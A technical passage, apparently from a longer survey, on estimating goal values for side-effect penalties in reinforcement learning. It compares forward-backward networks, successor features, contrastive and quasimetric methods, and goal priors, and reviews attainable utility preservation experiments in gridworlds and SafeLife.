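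In each state, the policy π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When z = z_r, this quantity is the policy's own value for the reward r. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own correct values can't be improved, so π_{z_r} is optimal for r, and F(s, a, z_r) · z_r is the optimal value.

The networks learn from recorded moves without any rewards. For each move from s to s′ by action a, the program draws a random task vector z and an unrelated state x from the data, and lowers the loss

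$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(x)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)\cdot\bar B(x)\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\big].$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term pulls the estimate for x towards γ times the estimate one step later, as in ordinary Q-learning. The last term raises the estimate for the state that the agent actually reached. Write m for the estimate F · B(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

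$$m(s,a,x)=\frac{P(x\mid s,a)}{\rho(x)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar m(s',\pi_z(s'),x)\big],$$

which is the usual one-step equation for discounted visits, divided by ρ(x). An extra term keeps the outputs of B from growing or shrinking without limit, because doubling B and halving F would leave the product unchanged.

A UVFA trained with a reward only at its goal learns little from most transitions, and in a continuous space the agent almost never reaches the goal exactly. The successor-measure loss avoids this problem because every transition provides a training signal for the state it reaches.

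The drawback is that training is circular, since F and B determine the policies and the policies determine what F and B should be. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the standard argument for convergence fails here, and they leave open whether training converges. They tested the method in a three-state environment where, as in the earlier example, the agent can wait or step into either of two dead ends. After 100,000 training steps, clear errors remained in the successor measure, the optimal values and the policies. Errors in such a small environment are a concern for a penalty that depends on small differences in value.

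### A penalty built on the two networks

Forward-backward networks would fit into a stepwise penalty as follows. Suppose the agent is in state s and considers action a.

1. Draw K goal states g₁, …, g_K from the training data.
2. Set each task vector to z_k = B(g_k).
3. Run F on (s, a, z_k) and on (s, ∅, z_k), where ∅ is doing nothing, and take the dot product of each output with z_k.
4. Subtract, apply f, and average:

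$$\frac{1-\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\Big(F(s,\varnothing,z_k)\cdot z_k-F(s,a,z_k)\cdot z_k\Big).$$

M starts counting at the next state, so each dot product estimates the optimal value of the state that the action leads to. The difference therefore estimates V*_g(b) − V*_g(s), up to the constants D_g and ρ(g).

Each sampled goal requires two runs of F. The program can compute the B outputs once and store them. For ten goals and a network with 25 million parameters, the runs of F take about 500 million multiplications per step, which is manageable.

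Averaging the task vectors and running F once would save time but give the wrong answer. The average of the vectors is the vector of the averaged reward, so the program would compute the optimal value for that reward, the shortcut that scores a dead end as an improvement. Touati and Ollivier do add B(g) for two targets, but to send an agent to whichever is closer, and they point out that the optimal values for that task are not a linear mixture of the values for the two targets.

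A reward of 1 at a single state g has the task vector ρ(g)B(g), but step 2 drops the ρ(g). This doesn't affect the policy, as Touati and Ollivier note, because scaling a reward doesn't change the best way to earn it. It does affect the penalty, because it divides the value of each goal by that goal's frequency in the data. In the example with two dead ends, suppose A makes up 10% of the data, B makes up 1%, and both goals have equal weight. Stepping into A makes B unreachable and gets a penalty of 45, while stepping into B makes A unreachable and gets 4.5. Both penalties should be 0.45.

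Drawing goals from the data, as in step 1, cancels the error. Goal B is then drawn a tenth as often as A but counts ten times as much, so on average every state in the data gets equal weight, as in relative reachability. This makes the estimate noisy, because a state that makes up a millionth of the data is almost never drawn and has a very large weight when it is.

Goals other than single states take longer to encode. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) needed about seven seconds to compute a new reward on stored states and three more to get the task vector. At that speed, a penalty couldn't use a new random reward function at every step, but it could use a pool of 1,000 prepared in under three hours. The reward also has to be computable by a program. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation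 Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out that nobody can label a dataset in advance if the reward is, for example, a person's live feedback. Their agent finds the task vector by trying out different ones, but they have so far tested it only on a 9 by 9 grid.

### What a short code loses

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues prove that no shorter code can be exact. On the two-box grid with five actions, d would have to be 2.4 million, or 485,100 if B takes only states. Zheng and colleagues also show that with a shorter code, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, a reward that is uncorrelated with every output of B has a task vector of zero, so its estimated value is zero, however large the reward.

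The method preserves only the rewards that can be written as a weighted sum of B's outputs. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* shows that F is the successor features of a rescaled B. The method therefore replaces each reward with the closest weighted sum of B's outputs, using the same least-squares formula as before.

A standard fact about least squares determines how much this flattens a goal. Suppose there are n equally common states, and each has its own goal with a reward of 1 in that state. After encoding with d numbers, the goals' rewards at their own states add up to d, so the average is d/n, and the rest of the reward is spread over other states. This is why the row of ten squares with a vase, which had 11 features and 20 states, gave an encoded reward of 11/20, or 0.55. On the two-box grid with d = 100, the average is 0.0002.

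Touati and Ollivier expect a low-dimensional representation to preserve long-range structure but blur local detail, and their maze experiments support this. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, while with 75 the representation was much sharper. About 100 dimensions were enough to navigate Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image.

For irreversible damage this bias is probably helpful. The vase's condition never changes under any policy that leaves it alone, so it is as long-range as a feature can be. Suppose training kept only two features, "vase whole" and "vase broken". The goal "on square x, vase intact" would give a reward of 0.1 in every state with an intact vase and 0 in every state with a broken one. Breaking the vase would reduce the goal's value to zero, and moving a square would not change it. Two learned features could therefore protect the vase better than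 the 11 hand-made ones, which made the penalty for breaking it too small, as long as the data include some broken vases.

This advantage disappears as the number of breakable objects grows. Ten objects have 1,024 possible combinations of broken and intact. Each combination is permanent if the robot leaves the objects alone, so all are equally long-range. If they are also equally common, a code of 100 numbers gives the goal combination a reward of about 0.1, averaged over all goals, when the correct reward is 1.

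Touati and Ollivier prove that if all the rewards of interest depend on only one part of the state, B can be learned from that part alone, while F still takes the full state as input. In Ms. Pac-Man, they gave B only the character's position. A designer could likewise give B the positions and conditions of the objects in a room and leave out the robot's joint angles, so that B's output represents what the penalty is meant to protect.

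### Ratios and distances

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets goal values from *contrastive learning*, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from random ones. Here, a match is a state-action pair and a state that came later on the same recorded trajectory. To do this well, the network has to estimate how many times more likely the later state is given the state-action pair than it is in the data overall. The dot product of the state-action embedding and the later state's embedding then serves as a value function for goals. Zheng and colleagues show that the forward-backward loss fits the same kind of ratio by regression, so both methods make rare states look valuable.

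A contrastive network usually outputs the logarithm of the ratio, so a penalty would have to exponentiate the output before subtracting. Overestimating the logarithm by 0.5 raises the value by 65%. A ratio learned from fixed recordings describes the policy that made them, so if the robot wandered at random, a distant goal looks almost unreachable even if a purposeful robot could reach it.

Zheng and colleagues accept a similar limit to make training stable. Their simplified method, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the recorded behavior, then improves on that behavior once for each task vector. In the three-state environment its errors fell below one in a million, though estimating the values of a fixed policy is an easier problem. It outscored the original method in eight of ten groups of control tasks. A penalty computed from its values would have the same limit, because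 they estimate what the recorded behavior would achieve, not what the best policy could.

Quasimetric methods learn a distance from each state to each goal, which can differ from the distance back. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use the fact that optimal goal-reaching values always have this structure, and they give guarantees that their method recovers those values. A variant by Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, also accounts for which moves the environment allows within a limited time, and it matches or beats earlier quasimetric methods on OGBench.

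| Method | What it estimates for goal g | Policy | Can it value other rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | discounted time at g, divided by g's frequency | best for g, as far as the code allows | yes, approximately |
| Contrastive, from recordings | how much likelier g becomes than its frequency | the one that made the recordings | for that policy only |
| Quasimetric | distance to g | best for g | no |

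For a penalty over single-state goals, the quasimetric form looks like the best fit. Raising γ to the power of the distance gives the chance of first arrival without a correction for visit frequency, and the distance from a broken vase back to an intact one can be as large as needed. At γ = 0.99, a distance of 460 steps reduces the value to 0.01. The form handles random events poorly, as well as goals with no single destination, such as AUP's random reward functions.

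### From mazes to humanoid robots

Early tests of forward-backward models used mazes and small simulated robots. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* found that, with a good dataset, these models reached 85% of the score of agents trained on the same data with the task rewards, across 13 standard control tasks.

Tirinzoni and colleagues have since applied the method to a simulated humanoid with a state of 358 numbers and an action of 69. Their model, *Meta Motivo*, learned from 30 million steps of interaction with the simulation and from 8,902 clips of human motion, about 29 hours in all, which pushed it towards lifelike movement. They tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and hundreds of motions to copy. The 25-million-parameter version averaged 73.4% of the score of the best methods trained separately for each task. It reached the target pose 48% of the time and a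 288-million-parameter version did so 66% of the time, compared with 98% for agents trained on each pose.

The gap between 66% and 98% is large when the values are used to compute a penalty. If the model fails to reach a reachable goal, its value for that goal is probably wrong too, and the penalty subtracts one such value from another.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, ran the same kind of model on a real robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. One model copied dances, held poses, followed reward functions such as "sit" or "walk while raising an arm", and got up after being dragged to the floor. Its task vectors, which came from a random subset of the stored states, were somewhat fragile. For one of the two rewards that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few subsets led to very poor behavior. A penalty should therefore use the same vector for both actions it compares.

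By late 2026 training had become quick. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 controller that sees terrain through a depth camera, using 192 million simulated steps and about ten hours on eight H200 chips. In November, *S-BFM* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added the robot's position in the room to what B encodes. In simulation its robot reached 74.6% of its target positions and poses, up from 43.5% for the best earlier method on that test, and its average final distance from the target fell from 1.67 meters to 0.26. It stayed on target for five seconds only 35.2% of the time, so the difference between reaching a goal and spending time there matters in practice too. Only the first of its three training stages is forward-backward learning. The later stages train a separate controller to imitate good motion, so F estimates values for a weaker policy than the final controller.

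None of these papers puts its estimator inside a side-effect penalty. They measure how well an agent performs the tasks it is given, and the humanoid models would miss most side effects. Tirinzoni and colleagues removed every clip in which a person handles an object, and their model can't handle objects or navigate. In P-BFM, B's input describes the robot's body but not its surroundings, so that the same instruction works on any terrain. Such a model gives the same code to a pose beside a whole vase and the same pose beside a broken one, so breaking the vase would add no penalty unless it also got in the robot's way.

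The results are much weaker on tasks where objects matter. Zheng and colleagues ran several zero-shot methods on OGBench's single-cube tasks, and the forward-backward model scored 2 out of 100, one-step FB scored 3, and the best of the other methods scored 30.

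## The goal distribution that an estimator assumes

Successor features and forward-backward networks learn without rewards, but they still assume a distribution over goals. They represent each goal as a task vector of, say, 50 or 100 numbers, which is too few to distinguish every reward function. Some goals therefore share a vector, and the best policy for that vector depends on how likely each of those goals is. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) derives the goal distributions that the standard methods imply. If a penalty uses a different distribution, its estimates can be wrong even after perfect training.

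### Goals that share a task vector

Researchers usually score these models by their average return over many test tasks. In Ollivier's notation, each test draws a reward function r from a distribution β, called the *prior*. The model turns r into a task vector Φ(r), and the policy for that vector then acts from a starting state s₀. The average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta}\Big[V_r^{\pi_{\Phi(r)}}(s_0)\Big].$$

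Ollivier proves that the best policy for a vector z is the optimal policy for the mean of all the goals that share z:

$$r_z=\mathbb{E}\big[r\mid\Phi(r)=z\big].$$

The proof works because one policy must serve all those goals, and in that case it is valid to average the rewards first. Ollivier and the penalties both assume that the agent knows its goal when it acts, but a shared vector discards part of that information.

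Suppose "reach A" and "reach B" share a vector in the earlier example with two dead ends. The estimator then returns the value of their averaged reward, so the irreversible step to A looks like a small gain. A short vector reintroduces the shortcut's error within each group of goals it merges. The error is harmless if the merged goals have the same best policy, and it is worst if they require opposite actions.

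### Four distributions over rewards

Ollivier treats four priors. *White noise* gives every state an independent random reward:

$$\beta(r)\propto\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)^2\big]\Big).$$

Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ is the data distribution. The rewards in AUP's random reward functions were also drawn independently for each state, but from the same range everywhere.

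The *Dirichlet prior* favors rewards that change little from one moment to the next. It replaces the average in the exponent with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)^2\big],$$

where s_t and s_{t+1} are consecutive states in the data and α is a small positive number. Take two equally common states, with α at 0.1. If a quarter of all recorded moves go from one to the other, as they might between neighboring floor squares, the correlation between their rewards is 0.83. If only one move in a thousand does, as when a vase breaks, the correlation is 0.02. So rewards vary smoothly across the floor but can differ sharply between a whole vase and a broken one. That seems closer to what people care about than white noise is.

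The *goal-reaching prior* picks one state from the data and assigns a reward of 1/ρ there and 0 everywhere else. In a continuous space, every value would be zero without that scaling, because the agent almost never reaches a single point exactly. Relative reachability uses the same kind of goal.

The *scattered prior* puts rewards on several random states, each with its own random weight, which may be negative. If the weights are normally distributed and are divided by the square root of the number of states, this prior approaches white noise as the number of states grows.

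The average score is linear in β, so a program can train on a mixture of priors by picking one at random at each step. The paper gives algorithms for all four, though its argument is theoretical.

### Why the standard projection fits noise and not single goals

Successor features encode a reward as the closest weighted sum of features, and the agent follows the best policy for that sum. The weights form the task vector. This approach is right under white noise because the part of the reward that the features can express is then independent of the remainder. The task vector therefore gives no information about the remainder, which averages zero, so the weighted sum is the mean of all the goals that share that task vector.

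This argument does not hold for single-state goals. In the row of ten squares with a vase, the 11 features give each of the 20 states a different task vector, so the vector identifies the goal completely. The mean of the goals that share a vector is therefore the goal itself, with a reward of 1 in one state. The projection still replaces that reward with a blurred one, which shrank the estimated loss from breaking the vase to a tenth of its proper size. The error came from decoding the vector as if the goals were noise, not from using too few features. A network with the same task vectors could learn the full loss if it trained on the real single-state rewards.

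Ollivier sees little need for zero-shot methods if every goal is a single state. It is better to give the network the goal directly, as in a UVFA, and train it with hindsight relabelling. In a finite environment, one feature would be enough to label the goals if it had a different value in every state. That no longer works once the mixture includes other kinds of reward.

Experiments mostly agree. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, compared several methods on scores from 0 to 100:

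| Task | Forward-backward | Successor features | Goal-conditioned Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, reach a place in a maze | 0 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 3 | 1 | 59 |
| Two-legged walker, reach a pose | 58 | 100 | 92 |
| Two-legged walker, move at a set speed | 64 | 38 | not applicable |

The walker's poses are an exception. The last row shows a kind of task that a goal-conditioned learner can't represent, because "move at this speed" isn't a state to reach.

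Part of the gap comes from the projection, not the features. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to increase the difference between the rewards it encodes for goal states and for all other states. On nine OGBench tasks with one type of learned features, least squares succeeded 31.1% of the time, the adjusted vector 39.1%, and a goal-conditioned learner built on the same type of features 37.7%. The goal-conditioned learner still did better on some tasks with objects, such as the one with two cubes. Longer vectors made least squares worse. In one maze, its success rate fell from 74.3% with 50 entries to 9.2% with 500, while the adjusted version stayed near 80% or above.

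A penalty couldn't use the adjusted vector directly, because the adjustment widens the gap between rewards and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. This helps the agent choose a direction, but the resulting values no longer measure how much the agent has lost.

### The best features, and what happens to one small object

The goal distribution also determines which features are best. Ollivier works out an extreme case with a single feature, a discount factor near 1, and an agent that can reach any state and stay there. Under white noise or the Dirichlet prior, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, so the agent in effect compares the rewards at those states and goes to the better one. This maximizes the average score, but a goal at any other state gets a task vector of zero, so a penalty would include no loss for it. Ollivier suggests mixing in sparse rewards but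 says it is unclear how much that would help.

In the other 2025 paper, *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier gets a more usable answer by assuming that the agent stays close to a *reference policy*, typically the one that collected the data. The agent incurs a large penalty for departing from that policy, and the results hold up to an error that shrinks with the square of the penalty's size. Under this assumption, the white noise, goal-reaching and scattered priors all lead to the same features.

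Each feature is itself a reward function. Its score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[A_r(s,a)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[r(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where the *advantage* A_r(s, a) is how much better or worse action a is than the reference policy's average choice when the reward is r. The best d features are the d highest-scoring reward functions that are uncorrelated in the data. In other words, they are the rewards for which the next action matters most.

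The discount factor γ changes the ranking of features. When γ is near 0, the best features capture fine differences between the currently available actions, but when it is near 1, they describe variation over long stretches of time and lose fine local detail. In a deterministic environment with γ near 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where Δ is the identity matrix minus the reference policy's transition matrix and the star marks the adjoint, which reverses the direction of time.

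A goal that depends on one small object can fall on either side of that line. Suppose the object has two conditions, each present half the time, and in every state the reference policy picks an action that switches the condition with probability h. Take the reward that pays 1 in one condition and −1 in the other. Its score works out to

$$\frac{\gamma^2(1-\lambda^2)}{(1-\gamma\lambda)^2},\qquad\lambda=1-2h.$$

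With γ = 0.99:

| How often the reference policy switches the condition | Score |
|---|---|
| one step in 2 | 1 |
| one step in 10 | 8 |
| one step in 100 | 44 |
| one step in 1,000 | 27 |
| one step in 10,000 | 4 |
| one step in 100,000 | 0.4 |

A cup that the robot nudges at every other step scores almost nothing, so the features would drop a goal about the cup's exact position. A door that opens and closes every hundred steps scores very well. But a vase that the reference policy breaks or replaces once in 10,000 steps scores below something that changes every ten steps, such as which half of the room the robot is in. With few features, the vase is left out, so breaking it adds no penalty for any goal. This becomes more likely as the recorded behavior becomes more careful.

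A higher discount factor would keep the vase in the features. At γ = 0.9999 the vase scores about 4,400 and the robot's half of the room about 9, but values at such long horizons are hard to learn, as the OGBench results showed. A goal that combines the vase with a place, such as "vase whole, robot by the window", needs a feature that changes whenever either part does, so it scores about as low as the part that changes faster. The features would keep "vase whole" but drop "robot by the window".

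The theory doesn't strictly cover permanent damage, because it requires a reference policy that keeps returning to every state. When objects can break, this is possible only if the recordings include fresh starts with new objects. The theory also assumes that the agent's policy stays close to the reference policy, whereas a penalty is supposed to measure the best the agent could achieve for each goal.

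Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning these features, but notes that forward-backward features came close to them in theory and were among the best in earlier comparisons. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* calls the same loss of local detail in forward-backward networks "reward blurring". Its staged encoding raised goal-reaching scores on a simulated arm by 15%. The improvement elsewhere was modest, and the paper concludes that expressivity was not the main limit in the environments it tested.

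The usual training error wouldn't reveal that the features omit the vase. Q-learning reduces the *Bellman gap*, the mismatch between a value and the reward plus the discounted next value. Ollivier proves that the squared gap, averaged over white-noise or single-state goals, equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features. In a room with 20 states and five actions, any 11 independent features leave an average of 89, whether or not one of them describes the vase.

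### No data, no weight

All four priors contain the data distribution ρ, which Ollivier uses for practical reasons. A program can estimate averages over ρ by sampling the data, while uniform sampling from a large state space would mostly produce irrelevant or impossible states, such as a robot with its arm inside a wall.

A state missing from the data can never be a goal under the goal-reaching or scattered priors. The white noise prior also gives rarely visited states little influence on the task vector, even though it gives them the largest random rewards. Each state contributes ρ(s)r(s)φ(s) to the average that determines the task vector, and the typical size of ρ(s)r(s) is the square root of ρ(s). A state that makes up a millionth of the data therefore contributes about a thousandth as much as one that made up all of it, and an absent state contributes nothing.

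The store of visited states in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiment had the same effect in practice, but here the effect follows from the definitions. A designer can increase the weight of rare states, which makes the estimates noisier, but reweighting cannot help states with no data. Jajoo and colleagues found that earlier zero-shot methods performed poorly when the data covered few states. Their own method still succeeded, but it too could learn only from the states in the data.

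### Choosing the training tasks

A zero-shot model is also trained on task vectors, and how they are sampled amounts to another goal distribution. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes a common sampling method for forward-backward networks. Half of the vectors are random points on a sphere, which correspond to random linear rewards. The other half are encodings of states from the data, which correspond to single-state goals.

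Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that the random half teaches the agent very little. For a task vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, they show that the variance in return between different policies is, on average,

$$\frac1d\sum_i\lambda_i,$$

where the λᵢ measure how much the policies differ in each direction of the feature space. Suppose behavior varies in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each. With d = 50 the average variance is 0.2, and with d = 1,000 it is 0.01. Most random tasks then reward all policies almost equally, so training noise drowns out the differences. A penalty that averaged over such tasks would have the same trouble, because breaking something would barely change most of their values.

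Their remedy is to take the task vectors from the recordings. For each stretch of recorded behavior, the program adds up the discounted features and scales the total to length 1. The result is the vector of that length that gives the stretch its highest score. The program then fits a smooth distribution to these vectors and trains on samples from it. Across three simulated robots and several types of features, zero-shot performance rose by about 20% on average. With vectors of 750 numbers or more, the original methods nearly failed on two of the robots, but the new one did not. Mixing random vectors back in usually made results worse.

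The estimates improve for goals that resemble what the recorded agent did, but Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that possible behavior that is rare in the data gets too little weight. This is a drawback for a side-effect penalty because, for example, a fire extinguisher that nobody has ever used would appear in few, if any, training tasks, although people have good reason to want it to stay usable.

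Frans and colleagues instead specify the distribution explicitly. Their training tasks are an equal mixture of single-state goals, random linear rewards and small random neural networks. A separate network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a task vector, so the encoding isn't limited to weighted sums of features. They leave out fully random rewards, which can't be compressed into a short vector. Agents trained on all three kinds of task had the highest total score, but the researchers call their choice of distribution "somewhat ad hoc".

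This method can use what a designer knows about the likely tasks. Frans and colleagues added random rewards that depended only on position or only on velocity, and goals learned from people could enter the mixture in the same way. Rewards could also come from recordings of people. The method of Bendib and colleagues infers rewards from behavior, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but produces a distribution of rewards instead of a single one. However, the vector it extracts identifies only the reward that the recorded behavior earns most of. The person may not have wanted that reward or been good at earning it.

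### Goals about combinations and histories

A combination of conditions, such as "vase whole and door locked", still depends on only one state, so a forward-backward network can represent it if its backward network B receives information about both conditions and its task vector is long enough. In the G1 controller in *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), as in P-BFM, B receives only the robot's own body state, so no task vector can express a reward that depends on a door or a cube.

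Goals that depend on the history of states are harder to represent, because the successor measure adds up discounted time in each state and discards the order. It can't distinguish stamping a letter before posting it from stamping it afterwards, unless the state records that the letter has been stamped. *Latent Jacobian Steer* also notes that a task vector is one command for a whole task, whereas its own tasks are sequences of effects in a fixed order.

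Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, widen the range of goals to any smooth function of the time spent in each state, such as "spread your time evenly". Standard forward-backward networks can fail at these goals because they tend to produce policies that always take the same action in a given state. For example, if there is only one state, no such policy can use two actions equally often. The paper's method rewards random action choice during training, then searches over task vectors for a good policy for each new goal. They prove that with perfect training, some vector gives a policy as close as desired to the best one. But computing a penalty would require this search for every sampled goal, and the goals still could not depend on the order of events.

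The table compares the candidate goal distributions with what each estimator can represent.

| Goal distribution | Goal-conditioned value function | Successor features | Forward-backward networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state equally likely | Accepts any state as a goal, but has to guess for states missing from the data | Exact only with about one feature per state | Blurred by a short vector; missing states get no weight |
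| Every visited state equally likely | The best fit, if training corrects for how often each state occurs | Can label each goal, but the projection blurs it | Scaling by 1/ρ evens out the weights; rare states add noise |
| Random linear rewards | Only if the network takes a task vector as its goal | Exact | Exact for weighted sums of B's outputs; weak training signal when vectors are long |
| Goals learned from people | Only goals that amount to reaching a state or set of states | Only weighted sums of the chosen features | Approximate, and only for conditions in B's input |
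| Combinations of conditions | Yes, but has to generalize to unseen combinations | Only combinations that have their own feature | Only with long vectors when there are many combinations |
| Histories | Only if the state records them | Only if the features record them | Only if the state records them; the soft version adds goals about total time, not order |

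## Penalties built on a few learnable goals

Every shared model compared above represents some goals imprecisely or leaves them out. A designer can instead learn the values of only a few goals well, which also takes less training. According to *Bilinear Value Networks* (2022), a Q-function for many goals needs substantially more data than one for a single goal, and its data efficiency depends on how well it generalizes to new goals.

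Attainable utility preservation (AUP) saves computation by penalizing any change in the best achievable score on only a few auxiliary rewards. It protects the goals people care about only if actions that damage those goals also change these scores.

### Random rewards in five gridworlds

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small levels, each with one possible side effect: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent used the same experience to learn the task and a table of Q-values for each of its reward functions, which assigned a random reward to each state. It moved at random for 4,000 episodes, then a fifth of the time for another 2,000.

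This agent avoided the side effect on every level except the one with the off-switch, where it compared disabling the switch with waiting for one step. It could still disable the switch after waiting, so the two actions had nearly the same auxiliary values. A second agent used the same learned values with a perfect model of each level, looked nine steps ahead, and passed all five levels. Relative reachability failed two levels, but Turner and his co-authors blame its baseline and its rule of penalizing only losses. They expect it to pass all five if it uses AUP's choices for both, so the gridworlds don't show that random rewards work better than treating every state as a goal.

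Five random rewards were usually enough, but Turner and colleagues say in a later summary that the crate level, which had the most states, needed more for consistent success. Results on that level also depended on the discount factor, which worked best at about 0.996. Lower values made the agent reluctant to move, and values closer to 1 made the auxiliary Q-values harder to learn.

### One number from a picture

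*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and earns reward for particular gray or red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Destroying one pattern adds about 4 points to this score.

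Assigning a random reward to every state is impractical here because a single level has billions of reachable states. Turner and his co-authors told the NeurIPS reviewers that learning the values of such rewards would take far too much experience. They also knew of a team that had tried to train agents to preserve reachability and found even one of the easy tasks far too hard.

Turner and colleagues therefore trained their agent in three stages:

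1. For 100,000 steps the agent moved at random. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it, learned to reduce each shrunken, grayscale picture of the game to a single number.
2. For the next million steps, that number served as the auxiliary reward, and a separate network learned its Q-values.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the value network stayed fixed and the agent learned the SafeLife task with the AUP penalty. The penalty's weight rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early tends to settle on doing nothing.

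Nobody chose what the number should mean. The unpenalized agent trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for the same five million steps, all on the task.

| Task | Paid for | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward, against the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | making gray cells in marked areas | 27.8% | higher |
| append-still | the same, with more green cells to avoid | 63% | lower |
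| append-spawn | the same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| prune-still-easy | removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |

On append-still, both agents trained for an extra million steps. Turner and his co-authors tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, so the 39% on append-spawn is probably a fairer guide than the 27.8%. The agents were tested on the same eight levels they trained on, and results varied a lot between sets of levels. In a separate sweep on append-still-easy, the penalized agent with the same default settings caused just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects and earned 98% of its reward.

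A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting picture led to fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, but also less reward. On append-spawn, where the picture changes by itself, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is that it can ignore changes that don't affect its auxiliary value.

Longer training generally didn't weaken the protection. Extending three runs per task from five million to 15 million steps reduced side effects by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but increased them by 17% on append-spawn.

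### Richer pictures and more rewards

Turner and his co-authors also tried a version without the autoencoder, in which the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels. On append-spawn, it matched the main version on reward and cut side effects by 48%. On the other tasks it helped only slightly, and on prune-still-easy it did no better than having no penalty. Unlike the main version, it kept the penalty's weight at 0.001 throughout, so the gap may not be due to the autoencoder alone.

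In the sweep, the autoencoder compressed each picture to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of them. Longer codes usually led to more side effects. The rewards built from them were harder to learn, which probably left the value network less accurate. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper objected that this makes it impossible to tell whether richer goals are worse for the penalty or only harder to estimate. The exception to shorter codes doing better was a run with a new level in every episode, where a code of 16 numbers showed the most promise, perhaps because one number is too few to describe so many levels.

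Adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, so the researchers were surprised that four or eight rewards did worse than one in SafeLife. This may be because the sweep over the number of rewards apparently kept the code at one number. Each reward is a weighted sum of the code, so all the rewards would have been that same number rescaled. An agent with eight auxiliary rewards would then have had eight networks trained separately on the same goal, and its poor results wouldn't show whether covering more goals helps.

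### When one goal can stand in for the rest

Turner and colleagues prove half of what a one-goal penalty needs. Suppose the agent can get from s to s′ and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way. Then for every reward function R with values between 0 and 1,

$$\big|V^*_R(s)-V^*_R(s')\big|\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, the largest possible value is about 33, and a move that the agent can undo in one step changes any optimal value by at most 1. Easily reversed moves therefore get a small penalty whatever the auxiliary goal is.

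Serious damage should also get a large penalty whatever the goal is, but there is no proof that it does. The researchers suspect that the optimal value of a state is "heavily correlated across reward functions", so that wrecking a pattern lowers the value of most goals, including whichever one the penalty uses. In a 2020 post on Turner's website, turntrout, Turner and Ratzlaff argue that any significant change to a level probably shifts the values of many reward functions, and that such changes are often hard to undo. The 2019 paper gives the everyday example that reading it leaves less time for woodworking.

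The strongest evidence against a general correlation comes from an experiment in the paper's reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, which used the task's reward as the auxiliary reward at one reviewer's suggestion. The agent caused about as many side effects as one with no penalty, because changes in its ability to do the task didn't track the damage to green cells. Random pixel sums also gave weak results. If almost any goal could stand in for the others, the task's reward and the pixel sums should have worked about as well as the autoencoder's number. That number may simply reflect how many live cells are in view. Green cells are alive, so the auxiliary reward would then partly track what the side-effect score measures.

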